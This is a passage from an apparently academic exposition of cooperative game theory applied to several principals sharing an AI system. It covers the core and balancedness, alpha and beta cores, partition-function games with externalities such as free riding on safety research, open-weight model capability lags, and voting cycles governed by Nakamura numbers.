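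If players 1 and 2 have equal shares in their pair, then the pair and player 3 form a balanced family. Both can attain (2, 0, 0), but the grand coalition cannot. If player 1 has the larger share, adding player 2 alone to the family balances it. Player 2 gets 0 in (2, 0, 0), so every coalition in the family can still attain it. If player 2 has the larger share, the same problem arises with (0, 2, 0).

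Predtetchinski and Herings solve this by letting the shares depend on the payoffs under consideration. At (2, 0, 0), player 2 has the larger share in the pair, so a balanced family must include another coalition with player 1. Every such coalition except the grand coalition limits player 1 to 0, so the family can no longer attain (2, 0, 0). At (0, 2, 0), the shares are reversed.

They prove that the core is nonempty if and only if the game is balanced for some rule of this kind. (The rule may allow several shares at the same payoffs, as long as it meets conditions on continuity and convexity.)

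To prove that a nonempty core implies such a rule, they start with an outcome x* in the core. For any payoffs x and coalition S, let g_S(x) be the payoffs we reach by moving all members of S up or down by the same amount until S can only just attain the result. They choose the shares π_S so that g_S(x) and g_S(x*) have the same weighted total. If S can attain x, then

π_S · x ≤ π_S · g_S(x) = π_S · g_S(x*) ≤ π_S · x*.

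The last step holds because S cannot improve on x*. Adding these inequalities over a balanced family gives π_N · x ≤ π_N · x* = π_N · g_N(x), so the grand coalition can attain x.

The condition has limited practical use because this proof builds the rule from an outcome already known to be stable. Principals still looking for a stable outcome would have to find a suitable rule some other way.

There is a more practical test when every coalition can use lotteries. Each attainable set is then convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its own payoffs. Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2007), in *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores*, explain that Billera also found an exact condition for this case. We choose exchange rates b_S between the payoffs of each smaller coalition's members, and write σ_S(b_S) for the largest total that S can attain at those rates. The core is nonempty if and only if,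 for some choice of rates,

σ_N(Σ λ_S b_S) ≥ Σ λ_S σ_S(b_S)

for all nonnegative weights λ_S. When players can make payments, these totals are finite only if the rates are one to one, and the test becomes the Bondareva–Shapley condition.

In game 2 with lotteries, we can choose rates that count only the member of each pair who gets 1. Each pair's total is then 1, so the right-hand side is the sum of the pairs' weights. The grand coalition can give 6 to the principal with the highest rate, which is always enough.

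### Recent extensions

The original theorem covers only what coalitions can produce for themselves. Bludov and Musin extend it to games in which coalitions can also threaten or veto each other. With threats, even the fractional core can be empty. In one of their examples, three players can produce nothing, but player 3 can block any outcome that gives players 1 and 2 less than 1 in total.

They show that the fractional core is nonempty under two conditions. The first is a form of convexity. The second is that, for each coalition, either both the coalition and the players outside it can make threats that outweigh what the other side can produce, or neither can. If the game is also balanced, the core itself is nonempty. This result is relevant to principals who could sabotage a rival AI as well as build their own, although the second condition fails if only one side can do serious damage.

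*Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (Bludov, 2026) connects Scarf's theorem more closely to the theorem for games with payments. Linear programming duality provides a point that satisfies a set of linear constraints, along with weights that are positive only for constraints the point satisfies with equality. Bludov proves that such a point and weights still exist when the constraints have curved boundaries, as long as the deviations from a straight line do not grow too quickly. In a game, each constraint requires that a certain coalition cannot improve on the outcome, and the weights identify a balanced family. The same result therefore yields both linear duality and Scarf's theorem. It shows that a stable agreement exists but does not give a faster way to find one.

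### When a shared AI is likely to satisfy the condition

The most favorable case is an AI whose work the principals can divide among themselves. Shapley shows that an economy is balanced if its members can trade and produce in any proportion and if no member finds a mixture of two outcomes worse than the worse of the two. Given a balanced family of coalitions, the economy can carry out each coalition's plan at a scale equal to that coalition's weight. The weights of the coalitions that include a given member add up to 1, so each member receives a mixture of outcomes that are all good enough for it, and the plans together use exactly the resources available. Principals who pool computing power and each use the AI for their own tasks are in roughly this position.

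An AI with a single set of objectives is a harder case because it cannot carry out all these plans at once. The three pairs' weights add up to 1.5, which is more than all of the AI's time, so an equal split gives each pair's policy only a third. If each pair could leave and get 2 for both members, the game would be balanced only if the grand coalition could attain (2, 2, 2). Rotating among the pairs' policies would give each principal only 4/3. A lottery over the lopsided AIs worth 6 gives each principal exactly 2, which is just enough. In general, lotteries and turns help only if the joint AI is sufficiently better than what smaller groups could build.

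Splitting the effort is more attractive when utilities are concave, meaning that each additional unit of effort is worth less than the last. Suppose each principal's payoff is 6 times the square root of its share of the AI's effort. An equal split gives each principal about 3.5, compared with 2 from the lottery. If each goal is worthless unless it receives all the effort, an equal split gives everyone 0, and the principals have to use a lottery or take turns.

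Indivisible assets, such as exclusive licenses, can also leave the core empty. *Stable allocations in discrete economies* (Echenique, Goel and Lee, 2022) gives an example in which three agents each own a left shoe and a right shoe. Each agent's best trade is with a different partner, which creates the same cycle as in game 2. But the paper also proves that Scarf's condition holds if each agent divides the items into acceptable and unacceptable ones and only cares how many acceptable items it gets. Principals with such preferences could share indivisible assets without a lottery. If they rank particular combinations of assets, as the shoe traders do, there may be no stable agreement unless they can use a lottery or take turns.

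## A breakaway coalition that expects the worst from those it leaves

In the games so far, principals who left the shared AI knew what they would get. But what they get often depends on what the others do next, since the others may compete with the new AI or refuse to work with it. To find a coalition's attainable set, we must therefore assume something about how outsiders react. The most cautious assumption is that they do whatever hurts the coalition most.

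Suppose A, B and C share an AI that gives A and B 1.5 each (the numbers are again invented). If A and B leave, they run one AI and C runs another. Each AI can work on either medicine or energy. A and B can build on C's results only if both AIs work in the same field:

| | C chooses medicine | C chooses energy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B choose medicine | 2 each | 0 each |
| A and B choose energy | 0 each | 2 each |

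We assume that no other coalition can gain by leaving, so the agreement is stable unless A and B can each get more than 1.5.

### The alpha and beta rules

Aumann defines what a coalition can secure in two ways, based on ideas he developed with Bezalel Peleg. Under the alpha rule, a coalition must first commit to a plan that gives its members the required payoffs whatever the outsiders do. If A and B commit to medicine, C can choose energy, and if they commit to energy, C can choose medicine. A and B can therefore secure only 0, so the agreement is stable.

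Under the beta rule, the coalition may choose its plan after the outsiders have chosen theirs. It can secure a given set of payoffs if, for each plan the outsiders might choose, it has a plan that gives its members at least those payoffs. A and B can always match C's field, so they can secure 2 each, and they block the agreement.

In symbols, let s be a plan for coalition S, let t be a plan for the outsiders, and let uᵢ(s, t) be the resulting payoff of principal i. Then:

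- S can secure x under the alpha rule if there is an s such that, for every t, uᵢ(s, t) ≥ xᵢ for all i in S.
- S can secure x under the beta rule if, for every t, there is an s such that uᵢ(s, t) ≥ xᵢ for all i in S.

These two rules define the alpha core and the beta core. A plan that works against everything the outsiders might do also works as a response to each of their choices, so a coalition that can block an outcome under the alpha rule can also block it under the beta rule. The grand coalition has no outsiders, so its options are the same under both rules. Every outcome in the beta core is therefore in the alpha core, but the example shows that the alpha core can also contain outcomes that are not in the beta core.

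### When randomizing closes the gap

Now suppose both sides can choose at random. If A and B toss a coin, they match C half the time and get an expected payoff of 1 each, whatever C does. They cannot secure more under the beta rule, because C can toss a coin too, and then whatever A and B choose matches only half the time. A and B can therefore secure exactly 1 each under either rule, so the agreement is stable under both.

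This assumes that A and B know the probabilities C uses but not the result of its coin toss. If they can wait to see which field C's AI works in, they can still get 2. An AI's field of work may be hard to hide for long, so randomizing may not protect the agreement in practice.

The gap closes here because A and B always get the same payoff, so they act like a single player whose payoff C tries to minimize. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that such a player can guarantee as much by committing to the right random mix of actions as by responding to its opponent's mix.

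This reasoning fails when the members of the coalition want different things. In Aumann's example, players 1 and 2 form a coalition and choose the row, while an outsider chooses the column. The entries are the payoffs of players 1 and 2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

One member's gain is always the other's loss, so the coalition can secure at least 0 for both members only if each gets exactly 0. If the outsider chooses Left with probability r, the coalition can achieve this by choosing Top with probability 1 − r. It can therefore secure (0, 0) under the beta rule. It cannot do so under the alpha rule, because no single probability works against every r.

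Aumann also considers a version in which both payoffs of 1 become 0, so player 2 loses one unit under Top and Left, and player 1 loses one unit under Bottom and Right. If the members want equal protection, they can limit their expected losses to 1/2 each under the alpha rule and 1/4 each under the beta rule. The alpha limit is higher because a fixed plan has to protect each member from its own worst case, even though the outsider cannot bring about both at once. An agreement under which each member loses 1/3 would therefore be stable under the alpha rule but not under the beta rule.

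Aumann thought the beta rule might be the more significant of the two because of its connection to repeated games. Suppose the same players play a game forever and care about their average payoffs. In a strong equilibrium, no coalition can gain by changing its members' strategies while everyone else's strategies stay the same. Those strategies can include punishing a coalition that deviates. Aumann found that the payoffs possible in a strong equilibrium of the repeated game are exactly the beta core of the game played once. To deter a coalition in the long run, outsiders need a punishment that still works after the coalition has adapted to it. Principals who run their AIs for years and can redirect them are probably closer to playing a repeated game than to making a single choice.

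### Scarf's theorem for the alpha core

Scarf (1971), in *On the Existence of a Cooperative Solution*, proved that the alpha core is nonempty if the game meets three conditions:

- Each player's set of strategies is convex, closed and bounded, so a player can mix any two of its options in any proportion.
- Payoffs are continuous, which means that they do not jump when plans change slightly.
- Payoffs are quasi-concave in everyone's strategies together. If we mix two complete plans for all the players, no player gets less than it would from the worse of the two.

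The third condition is the most demanding. The usual theorem for the existence of a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy unilaterally, requires each player's payoff to be quasi-concave only in that player's own strategy.

As *On the core of normal form games with a continuum of players* (2019) explains, Scarf converted the game into attainable sets and showed that their core is nonempty. The link is balancedness, the condition in his 1967 theorem. We can see how it works with three pairs. Suppose each pair has a plan that secures 1 for both its members under the alpha rule. Let each principal adopt a strategy halfway between its parts in its two pairs' plans. For A, the result is halfway between two situations:

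- A and B follow their pair's plan, while C does what it would do in its pair with B.
- A and C follow their pair's plan, while B does what it would do in its pair with C.

A gets at least 1 in both situations, because each pair's plan works whatever the outsider does. By the third condition, A also gets at least 1 from the mixture. The same is true of B and C, so the grand coalition can attain (1, 1, 1). This argument fails under the beta rule, where a pair's plan may succeed only against a particular choice by the outsider.

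The medicine and energy example does not meet the third condition, even with randomization. A and B each get 2 if both AIs work on medicine or both work on energy. If each side chooses its field by a separate coin toss, A and B each expect only 1. The condition is easier to meet when the principals contribute effort to common projects and have concave utilities.

No similar guarantee exists for the beta core. *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core* (Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis, 2025) reports that Scarf showed it is easy to construct games with an empty beta core. Two principals, A and B, are enough if they cannot randomize. Suppose A gets 1 and B gets 0 if their AIs work in the same field, and the payoffs are reversed if the AIs work in different fields. Under the beta rule, each principal can secure 1 alone by choosing last. No outcome gives both 1, so the beta core is empty. Under the alpha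 rule, each can secure only 0, so every outcome is stable.

The contradiction arises because the two principals cannot both choose last. If they can randomize, each can secure only 1/2, and a lottery that gives them equal chances is stable. Aumann proved more generally that when players in a finite game can randomize, the beta rule never gives such conflicting powers to coalitions that share no members. Coalitions that do share members, such as the three pairs, can still make incompatible demands.

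Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis extend the theorem for the alpha core to players whose preferences do not fit any utility function. One application is to preferences that come from voting, which is useful when a principal is itself a group, because majority votes can favor x over y, y over z, and z over x. The players' preferences must still be convex, which excludes some of these cycles.

### Agents who cooperate without communicating

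The agents in Treutlein's model live in distant parts of the universe and cannot communicate or enforce an agreement. They reason in similar ways, so each can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the others will cooperate too. But an agent might decide to cooperate with only some of the others, so it matters whether coalitions are stable.

He assumes that utilities are additively separable, meaning that an agent's utility is the sum of separate contributions from every agent. In one example, three agents have these options:

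| | Own goals | Goals of 1 and 2 | Everyone's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's contributions | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Agent 2's contributions | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Agent 3's contributions | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | – |

If all three agents pursue their own goals, they get (3, 3, 3). With this outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution gives them about (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). To reach it, agents 1 and 2 spend two thirds of their effort on everyone's goals and the rest on the goals the two of them share, while agent 3 works only for itself.

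But agents 1 and 2 can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, whatever agent 3 does. The bargaining solution is therefore outside the alpha core. The core is not empty, since it contains outcomes such as (5, 5, 3), where agent 3 gets no more than it would if nobody cooperated. The bargaining solution gives the largest gain to agent 3, which has the least to offer the others, so agents 1 and 2 have good reason to leave agent 3 out.

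This instability remains however the coalition expects agent 3 to react. A coalition that can gain even when outsiders do their worst can also gain when they do anything else, so an agreement outside the alpha core is unstable whatever we assume about how outsiders react.

The alpha core can be empty, but Treutlein uses Scarf's 1967 theorem to prove that it is never empty when utilities are additively separable. He also proves a stronger result in which outsiders cannot make pure threats. They may form any coalitions among themselves, but each coalition chooses only plans that it could not change to benefit one member without making another worse off. A coalition that leaves still expects the worst of these plans. This makes leaving more attractive than under the alpha rule, but a stable outcome still exists.

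Stability is harder to achieve if a coalition expects outsiders to act as they would in a Nash equilibrium, each pursuing its own goals. Treutlein calls the resulting core the Nash equilibrium core and shows that it can be empty. In his example, agents 1 and 2 each produce 5 for themselves and 5 for agent 3 when they act alone. Agent 3 produces another 5 for itself, so the payoffs are (5, 5, 15). If agents 1 and 2 cooperate, they can get 8 each, but agent 3 then gets only 5. They can also each produce 3 for agent 1, 3 for agent 2 and 6 for agent 3, which gives everyone more than acting alone.

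To prevent agents 1 and 2 from leaving together, an agreement has to give one of them at least 8. It also has to give the other at least 5 and agent 3 at least 15, because each expects this much if it leaves and the others act alone. No agreement can meet all three conditions. If agent 3 gets 15 and agent 2 gets 5, agent 1 can get at most about 7.1, and the same limit applies to agent 2 if agent 1 gets 5.

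Agent 3's demand for 15 depends on agents 1 and 2 not cooperating after it leaves, even though they would gain from cooperating. In the version that excludes pure threats, agent 3 must allow for their cooperation and can count on only 5. The outcome (8, 8, 5) is then stable.

Treutlein concludes that the Nash equilibrium is a poor starting point for bargaining. He suggests starting instead from what each agent could secure alone if the others chose the plan worst for it, excluding pure threats. But in his first example each agent's fallback is still 3, so the bargaining solution is the same unstable one as before. Starting from an outcome in the core would work, since no coalition blocks an outcome that gives everyone at least as much as a stable one. But the agents would have to find a stable outcome before they could bargain.

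### Threats that outsiders would not carry out

The main objection to the alpha core is that outsiders may have no reason to do their worst. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, illustrate this with two competing firms. The firms have no production costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Together they can earn 36 by producing 6 units. If they do not cooperate, each produces 4 and earns 16.

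An agreement that gives one firm 35 and the other 1 is in the alpha core, because the first firm could produce 12 units and drive the price to 0. But the first firm would then earn nothing too. The second firm can reasonably expect 16 if the talks fail, so it would not accept 1. The beta rule also allows this agreement, because the second firm has no profitable response to an output of 12. Ray and Vohra argue that a coalition should instead consider the equilibrium that would follow if it left. The next section covers their approach.

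The agreement between A, B and C has the same weakness. Neither rule uses C's own payoffs. Suppose C gets 2 from the shared AI. If A and B leave, C gets 1 if the two AIs work in the same field and 0 otherwise, so C would lose 1 by choosing a different field. If A and B expect C to act in its own interest, they will leave and get 2 each. The agreement lasts only if they believe C would accept a loss to punish them.

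Some versions of the core exclude the least plausible threats. Gutierrez, Kraus and Wooldridge (2019), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, study software agents whose goals are conditions on how a system behaves over time. They first define a core in which a breakaway coalition expects the worst possible reaction, then one in which it considers only reactions that leave the outsiders no worse off than before it left.

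Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis exclude threats that outsiders lack the resources to carry out. In their example, each of three agents owns one unit of a good, which we can think of as computing power. An agent's payoff is the amount it uses minus the larger of the amounts that the other two use. Under an agreement that gives agent 1 nothing and the others 1.5 units each, agent 1's payoff is −1.5. If agent 1 leaves, it can use its own unit.

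Under an earlier version of the alpha rule, agent 1 must allow for the others using 3 units each, although they own only 2 between them. Its payoff could then fall to −2, so it stays. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis limit each outsider's threat to what it could get in some coalition smaller than the grand coalition, which is at most 2 units. Agent 1 is then sure of at least −1, so it leaves. They prove that a stable agreement still exists under this rule when the game meets conditions similar to Scarf's. If the outsiders' threats must be feasible for them as a group, the core can be empty with three agents.

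Taking threats into account also gives principals a reason to prepare threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* points out that a related rule, for dividing gains when side payments are possible, rewards players for inventing worse ways to hurt each other, even if they never use them. Under the alpha rule, a principal could likewise make a favorable agreement stable by developing the means to sabotage any AI the others might build without that principal.

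## A rival AI project that affects those left behind

The payoff to a coalition that leaves a shared AI can depend on how the remaining principals organize themselves. Suppose A leaves to build another AI. B and C might keep running the shared AI together, or each might build its own. A's payoff can differ between the two cases because each group's AI has externalities, meaning effects on people outside the group.

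In this invented example, the shared AI spends part of its time testing AI systems for dangerous faults. The results are public, so a principal who leaves can still use them without contributing.

| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three share an AI | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A leaves, B and C stay together | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A leaves, B and C split up | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A leaves, B and C retaliate | −5 | 1 | 1 |

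The payoffs follow the same pattern if B or C leaves. Each member of a pair that leaves gets 2.5, so only a principal who leaves alone might gain. B and C could retaliate by cutting A off from data that all three need, but they would lose something too.

### The partition function

A partition sorts all the principals into separate groups. Three principals have five partitions: one with all three together, one with each alone, and three with one principal alone and the other two paired. *On the effects of a common-pool resource on cooperation among firms* (2016) credits Thrall and Lucas with introducing, in 1963, games in which a coalition's payoff depends on the whole partition. The function that describes such a game is called a partition function.

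For each coalition S in each partition π, the partition function gives one total, v(S, π), if utility is transferable, and an attainable set, V(S, π), if there are no side payments. The games in the earlier sections that ignored outsiders are the special case in which V(S, π) is the same for every partition π containing S.

This takes much more information than an ordinary game. Ten principals can form 1,023 coalitions but 115,975 partitions. We also have to decide how each group would behave, because the partition alone does not determine A's payoff. B and C are together whether or not they retaliate. A common solution is to assume that each group does what is best for its own members, which rules out the retaliation in this example.

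### What A expects from B and C

To decide whether (3, 3, 3) is stable, we have to choose what A expects after leaving:

| What A expects B and C to do | A's payoff | Is (3, 3, 3) stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay together | 4 | No |
| Split up | 2 | Yes |
| Retaliate | −5 | Yes |

Once we choose an expectation for every coalition, each coalition has a single attainable set again. We can then use the usual definition of the core, and Scarf's theorem applies if the resulting game is balanced.

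A may also be unsure how B and C will respond if it leaves. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) lets each coalition assign probabilities to the ways outsiders might group themselves. If A rules out retaliation, it gains by leaving only if the probability that B and C stay together is above 50%. If A sees a 10% chance of retaliation, the probability that they stay together has to be above 85%. A small chance of a severe reaction can therefore keep A in the agreement even if A thinks B and C are much more likely to stay together.

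### The gamma core

The gamma core assumes that the outsiders split up and each does what is best for itself. In *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (1997), Chander and Tulkens developed it for countries that pollute each other. They rejected the alpha rule, under which the outsiders would pollute as much as possible.

In their model, a country must give up some output to reduce its pollution, and every country benefits from the reduction. Without an agreement, each country considers only the harm to itself, so there is too much pollution. Chander and Tulkens construct an agreement under which all countries reduce pollution to the efficient level. Each country receives compensation for the output it gives up and pays a share of the total cost in proportion to how much a little more pollution would harm it.

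They prove that this agreement is in the gamma core if harm is proportional to pollution. If it is not, the result still holds when all countries value pollution reductions equally, or when the benefits of further reductions do not fall too much as pollution declines.

The proof relies on payments between countries, so it does not generally apply to principals who cannot pay each other. If the countries are identical, however, the payments cancel out, so the agreement works without them.

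The outsiders' reason for splitting up is less clear. In our example, B and C get 2.5 each by staying together and only 2 by splitting up. They could agree in advance to shut down the shared AI if anyone leaves, but A would have to believe they would not cancel this agreement afterwards. *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) defends the gamma core for coalitions that can freely merge or break apart and that care about final rather than immediate payoffs.

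### The delta assumption

Under the delta assumption, the outsiders stay together as one group. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trace this assumption and the gamma assumption to Hart and Kurz's *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (1983). Hart and Kurz wanted to explain which coalitions form and last. The delta assumption is plausible for an AI that already exists, because the remaining owners can keep running it.

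This assumption makes a stable agreement harder to reach in our example. Each principal expects 4 from leaving alone but gets only 3 from the shared AI, so the core is empty. The three principals cannot all be right, though, because each gets 2 if they all leave.

There seems to be no general existence result for the delta assumption comparable to Chander and Tulkens's theorem. Chander and Tulkens remark that the core of their game would probably be smaller, and might be empty, if outsiders stayed together. They also discuss a 1993 model by Carraro and Siniscalco in which a coalition continues when one of its members leaves. In that model, the advantage of leaving grows with the size of the coalition, so only small coalitions last.

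### The recursive core

With the recursive core, we first work out what the outsiders would agree on among themselves, rather than assuming their reaction in advance. We then use the result to decide whether the coalition gains by leaving. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute this approach to Huang and Sjöström (2003) and Kóczy (2007).

In our example, B and C would stay together because 2.5 is better than 2. A can therefore expect 4, and the agreement is unstable. If staying together gave B and C only 1.5 each, they would split up, A would get 2, and the agreement would be stable.

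The outsiders' reaction can also depend on who leaves. *Modelling transfer profits as externalities in a cooperative game-theoretic model* (2019), which studies natural gas networks, has an example with three players whose coalitions can divide their totals freely:

| Groups | Total for each group |
|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | A: 0, B: 3, C: 0 |
| A and B together | AB: 2, C: 1 |
| A and C together | AC: 2, B: 2 |
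| B and C together | BC: 2, A: 1 |
| All together | ABC: 4 |

If A leaves, B refuses to stay with C, because B can get 3 alone and the pair has only 2 to divide, so A gets 0. If B leaves, A and C stay together, because they have 2 as a pair and nothing separately, so B gets 2. By the same reasoning, C, like A, gets 0 by leaving, and a division of (1, 2, 1) is stable.

The gamma core of this game is empty. If B expects A and C to split up, it demands 3. A and C can get 2 as a pair, so the three would need 5 in total, but they have only 4.

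Ray and Vohra define equilibrium binding agreements in a related way, starting with everyone alone and working up to larger groups. A set of groups is stable if no members can gain by breaking away, given any further splits that would follow. Groups in this model can break up but cannot merge.

Adding a third firm to their example from the previous section shows how this works. Together, the three firms earn 36, or 12 each. If one leaves and the other two stay together, each side earns 16, so the two partners get only 8 each. They would do better to split up, since three separate firms earn 9 each. A firm that leaves should therefore expect 9, not 16, and it has no reason to leave because it earns 12 by staying.

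The recursive core can still be empty, even if at least one group of outsiders could reach a stable outcome among themselves. *Spectrum Leasing as an Incentive towards Uplink Macrocell and Femtocell Cooperation* (2011), a study of mobile networks, incorrectly claims that this condition is enough for a recursive core to exist. In game 2 from the earlier sections, without payments or lotteries, any two principals can reach a stable agreement if the third leaves. But the pairs have no effect on outsiders, so the recursive core is the same as the ordinary core, which is empty.

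### Free riding on a safe shared AI

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos distinguish games in which a coalition benefits when outsiders merge from games in which it loses. When mergers help the coalition, the gamma assumption gives the lowest estimate of what it gets by leaving, and the delta assumption gives the highest. When mergers hurt it, the order is reversed.

Safety research can have helpful effects of this kind. Suppose each of four principals has a payoff of Q − q²/2, where Q is the total amount of safety work and q²/2 is the burden of doing its own amount, q. A principal working alone does 1 unit, because it ignores the benefits to others. In a group, each member does as many units as the group has members.

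| | Principal who leaves | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | – | 8 |
| One leaves, the others stay together | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Everyone works alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A principal gains by leaving if the others continue to work together, because it benefits from their 9 units of work while doing only 1 itself. If its departure ends the cooperation, its payoff falls from 8 to 3.5. The agreement is therefore in the gamma core but unstable under the delta assumption. It is also unstable under the recursive approach, because none of the remaining three can gain by also leaving.

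With three principals, each gets 4.5 from the full agreement and the same from leaving while the others stay together. With four or more, a principal does better by leaving and free riding, and the gain grows with the number of principals. Sharing the safety results only with members makes leaving less attractive, but it could also make the rival AI less safe, which might harm everyone.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos give conditions under which an equal division is stable in games with helpful effects. They assume that players can make payments and that coalitions of the same size are equally strong. Potential defectors must also have enough doubt that the outsiders will stay together, and this doubt must grow with the number of players. They justify the growing doubt by the difficulty of coordinating many players.

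### Races and unsafe rivals

In a race to build the best AI, a principal may prefer its competitors to be divided. Suppose A, B and C again get 3 each from a shared AI, but A is the strongest developer:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three share an AI | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A competes with B and C together | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All three compete | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |

A would leave if it expected B and C to split up, so the agreement is outside the gamma core. But B and C do better as a pair, and A gets only 1 if they stay together. If no other coalition can gain by leaving, the agreement is therefore stable under both the delta assumption and the recursive approach. Expecting B and C to stay together discourages A from leaving here, whereas the same expectation encourages it in the safety example.

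A rival AI can also harm everyone directly. Suppose A's own AI is worth 1.5 more to A than the shared AI, but its accidents lower each of the three principals' payoffs by 1. A's payoff rises from 3 to 3.5, so A blocks the agreement even though B and C fall from 3 to 2. If side payments were possible, B and C could each offer A a little over 0.25 to stay. Since they aren't, B and C can only offer to change what the shared AI does.

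A rival AI may be harmful or not depending on how people use it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a dispute about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent many more. A critic quoted in the article considers this overstated and argues that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities, because attackers adapt faster than defenders.

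### How good would a rival AI be?

Principals who leave could use an open-weight model instead of building an AI from scratch, so these models roughly indicate what principals could get by leaving. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

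Other estimates vary with the task and the method:

| Source | What it measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks, with GLM-5.2 as the best open model | 4–7 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
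| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that some developers train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* speculates that the gap may be even larger in real work. But part of the measured gap on private benchmarks may come from outside companies running the open models badly.

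How much a principal would lose by leaving depends on what it needs the model for, as well as on how many months the open model lags behind. A hospital that wants help with appointments may hardly notice a six-month lag, while a company defending its network against the newest attacks might find the same model inadequate. A coalition with its own data, engineers and computing power could also improve the open model or build a better one.

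These exit options also depend on people outside the agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models, many of them open, could fall up to nine months behind. It cites tighter US chip controls and stronger defenses against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If open models fall further behind, principals who rely on them have less to gain by leaving, even if the shared AI stays the same.

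### People who are not principals

The core protects only principals. Suppose the shared AI could follow a policy that gives principals A, B and C a payoff of 3 each but seriously harms the residents of a nearby town. Another policy would give the principals 2.9 each and harm nobody. All three principals prefer the first policy, so they can block the second, and the core excludes it. The residents cannot block the harmful policy because they are not principals.

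The residents would need a veto over the AI's policy, or a law that prevents any coalition from choosing the harmful one. Making them a fourth principal would not be enough, because A, B and C would still block the harmless policy if they could run the harmful one without the residents.

Such a law would also have to cover rival AIs. If it applied only to the shared AI, A, B and C could leave together and follow the harmful policy with another system. Existing oversight may have a similar gap. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed frontier models but reportedly not yet open-source models.

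## A committee that sets an AI's objectives by vote

When principals govern a shared AI by vote, a group that dislikes the current policy can outvote the others instead of leaving to build a rival. A winning coalition is a group with enough votes to set the AI's policy whatever everyone else wants. Only a winning coalition can block a policy.

Majority voting gave the hospital, the university and the insurer a stable choice among their five policies. It does not always do so. Suppose A, B and C rank three policies as follows:

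| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | z |
| B | y | z | x |
| C | z | x | y |

A and C prefer x to y, A and B prefer y to z, and B and C prefer z to x. Whichever policy the committee chooses, two of its members want to replace it. This is a voting cycle, and it leaves the core empty.

### Votes on a list of policies

Whether a cycle is possible depends on the number of policies and on how much the winning coalitions overlap. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) measures this overlap with the Nakamura number, the size of the smallest collection of winning coalitions with no member in common. When three principals, A, B and C, decide by majority, any two winning coalitions share a member, but no one belongs to all three of AB, BC and CA, so the Nakamura number is 3.

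Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that, if each principal's own preferences are free of cycles, a core exists for every combination of preferences if and only if the number of options is finite and smaller than the voting rule's Nakamura number. For three principals who decide by majority, the Nakamura number is three, so they are guaranteed a core with two policies but not with three.

Every step of a voting cycle needs a winning coalition. If the cycle has fewer steps than the Nakamura number, these coalitions share a member. That member would have to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, which we have ruled out. A finite list of policies without a cycle contains one that no other policy beats.

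Suppose nine principals need seven votes to change the policy. Each winning coalition leaves out at most two of them, so any four coalitions together leave out at most eight and must share a member. Five coalitions can together leave out all nine, so the Nakamura number is 5 and the committee is safe with up to four policies. In general, for n principals and a threshold of q votes, with q less than n, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up.

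*The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011) notes that the number is infinite in what the theory calls a weak game, where some principal belongs to every winning coalition and so has a veto. Any finite list is then safe, because nobody can replace the veto holder's favorite. If nobody has a veto, the number cannot exceed the number of principals, as *Computability of simple games* (2007) explains. Nine principals without a veto can therefore be sure of a stable choice from at most eight policies, and a shared AI has far more possible policies than that. (The proportional veto core, which a later section covers, avoids cycles by letting each group veto a share of the options.)

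### Policies that vary by degree

Many choices about an AI are matters of degree, such as how much it may do without asking first. The committee then has infinitely many options, but principals usually prefer policies close to their own ideal, which can prevent voting cycles.

Suppose the committee votes only on the AI's level of autonomy, and members A, B and C want levels of 0, 2 and 6. The median, 2, is in the core because A and B both oppose any higher level, and B and C both oppose any lower one.

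Now add a second question, how much of the AI's work to publish. A wants little of either, at (0, 0), B wants autonomy, at (6, 0), and C wants publication, at (0, 6). Each principal prefers policies closer to its ideal point. The table gives the distances for three policies:

| Policy | Distance from A's ideal | Distance from B's ideal | Distance from C's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
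| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.7 |

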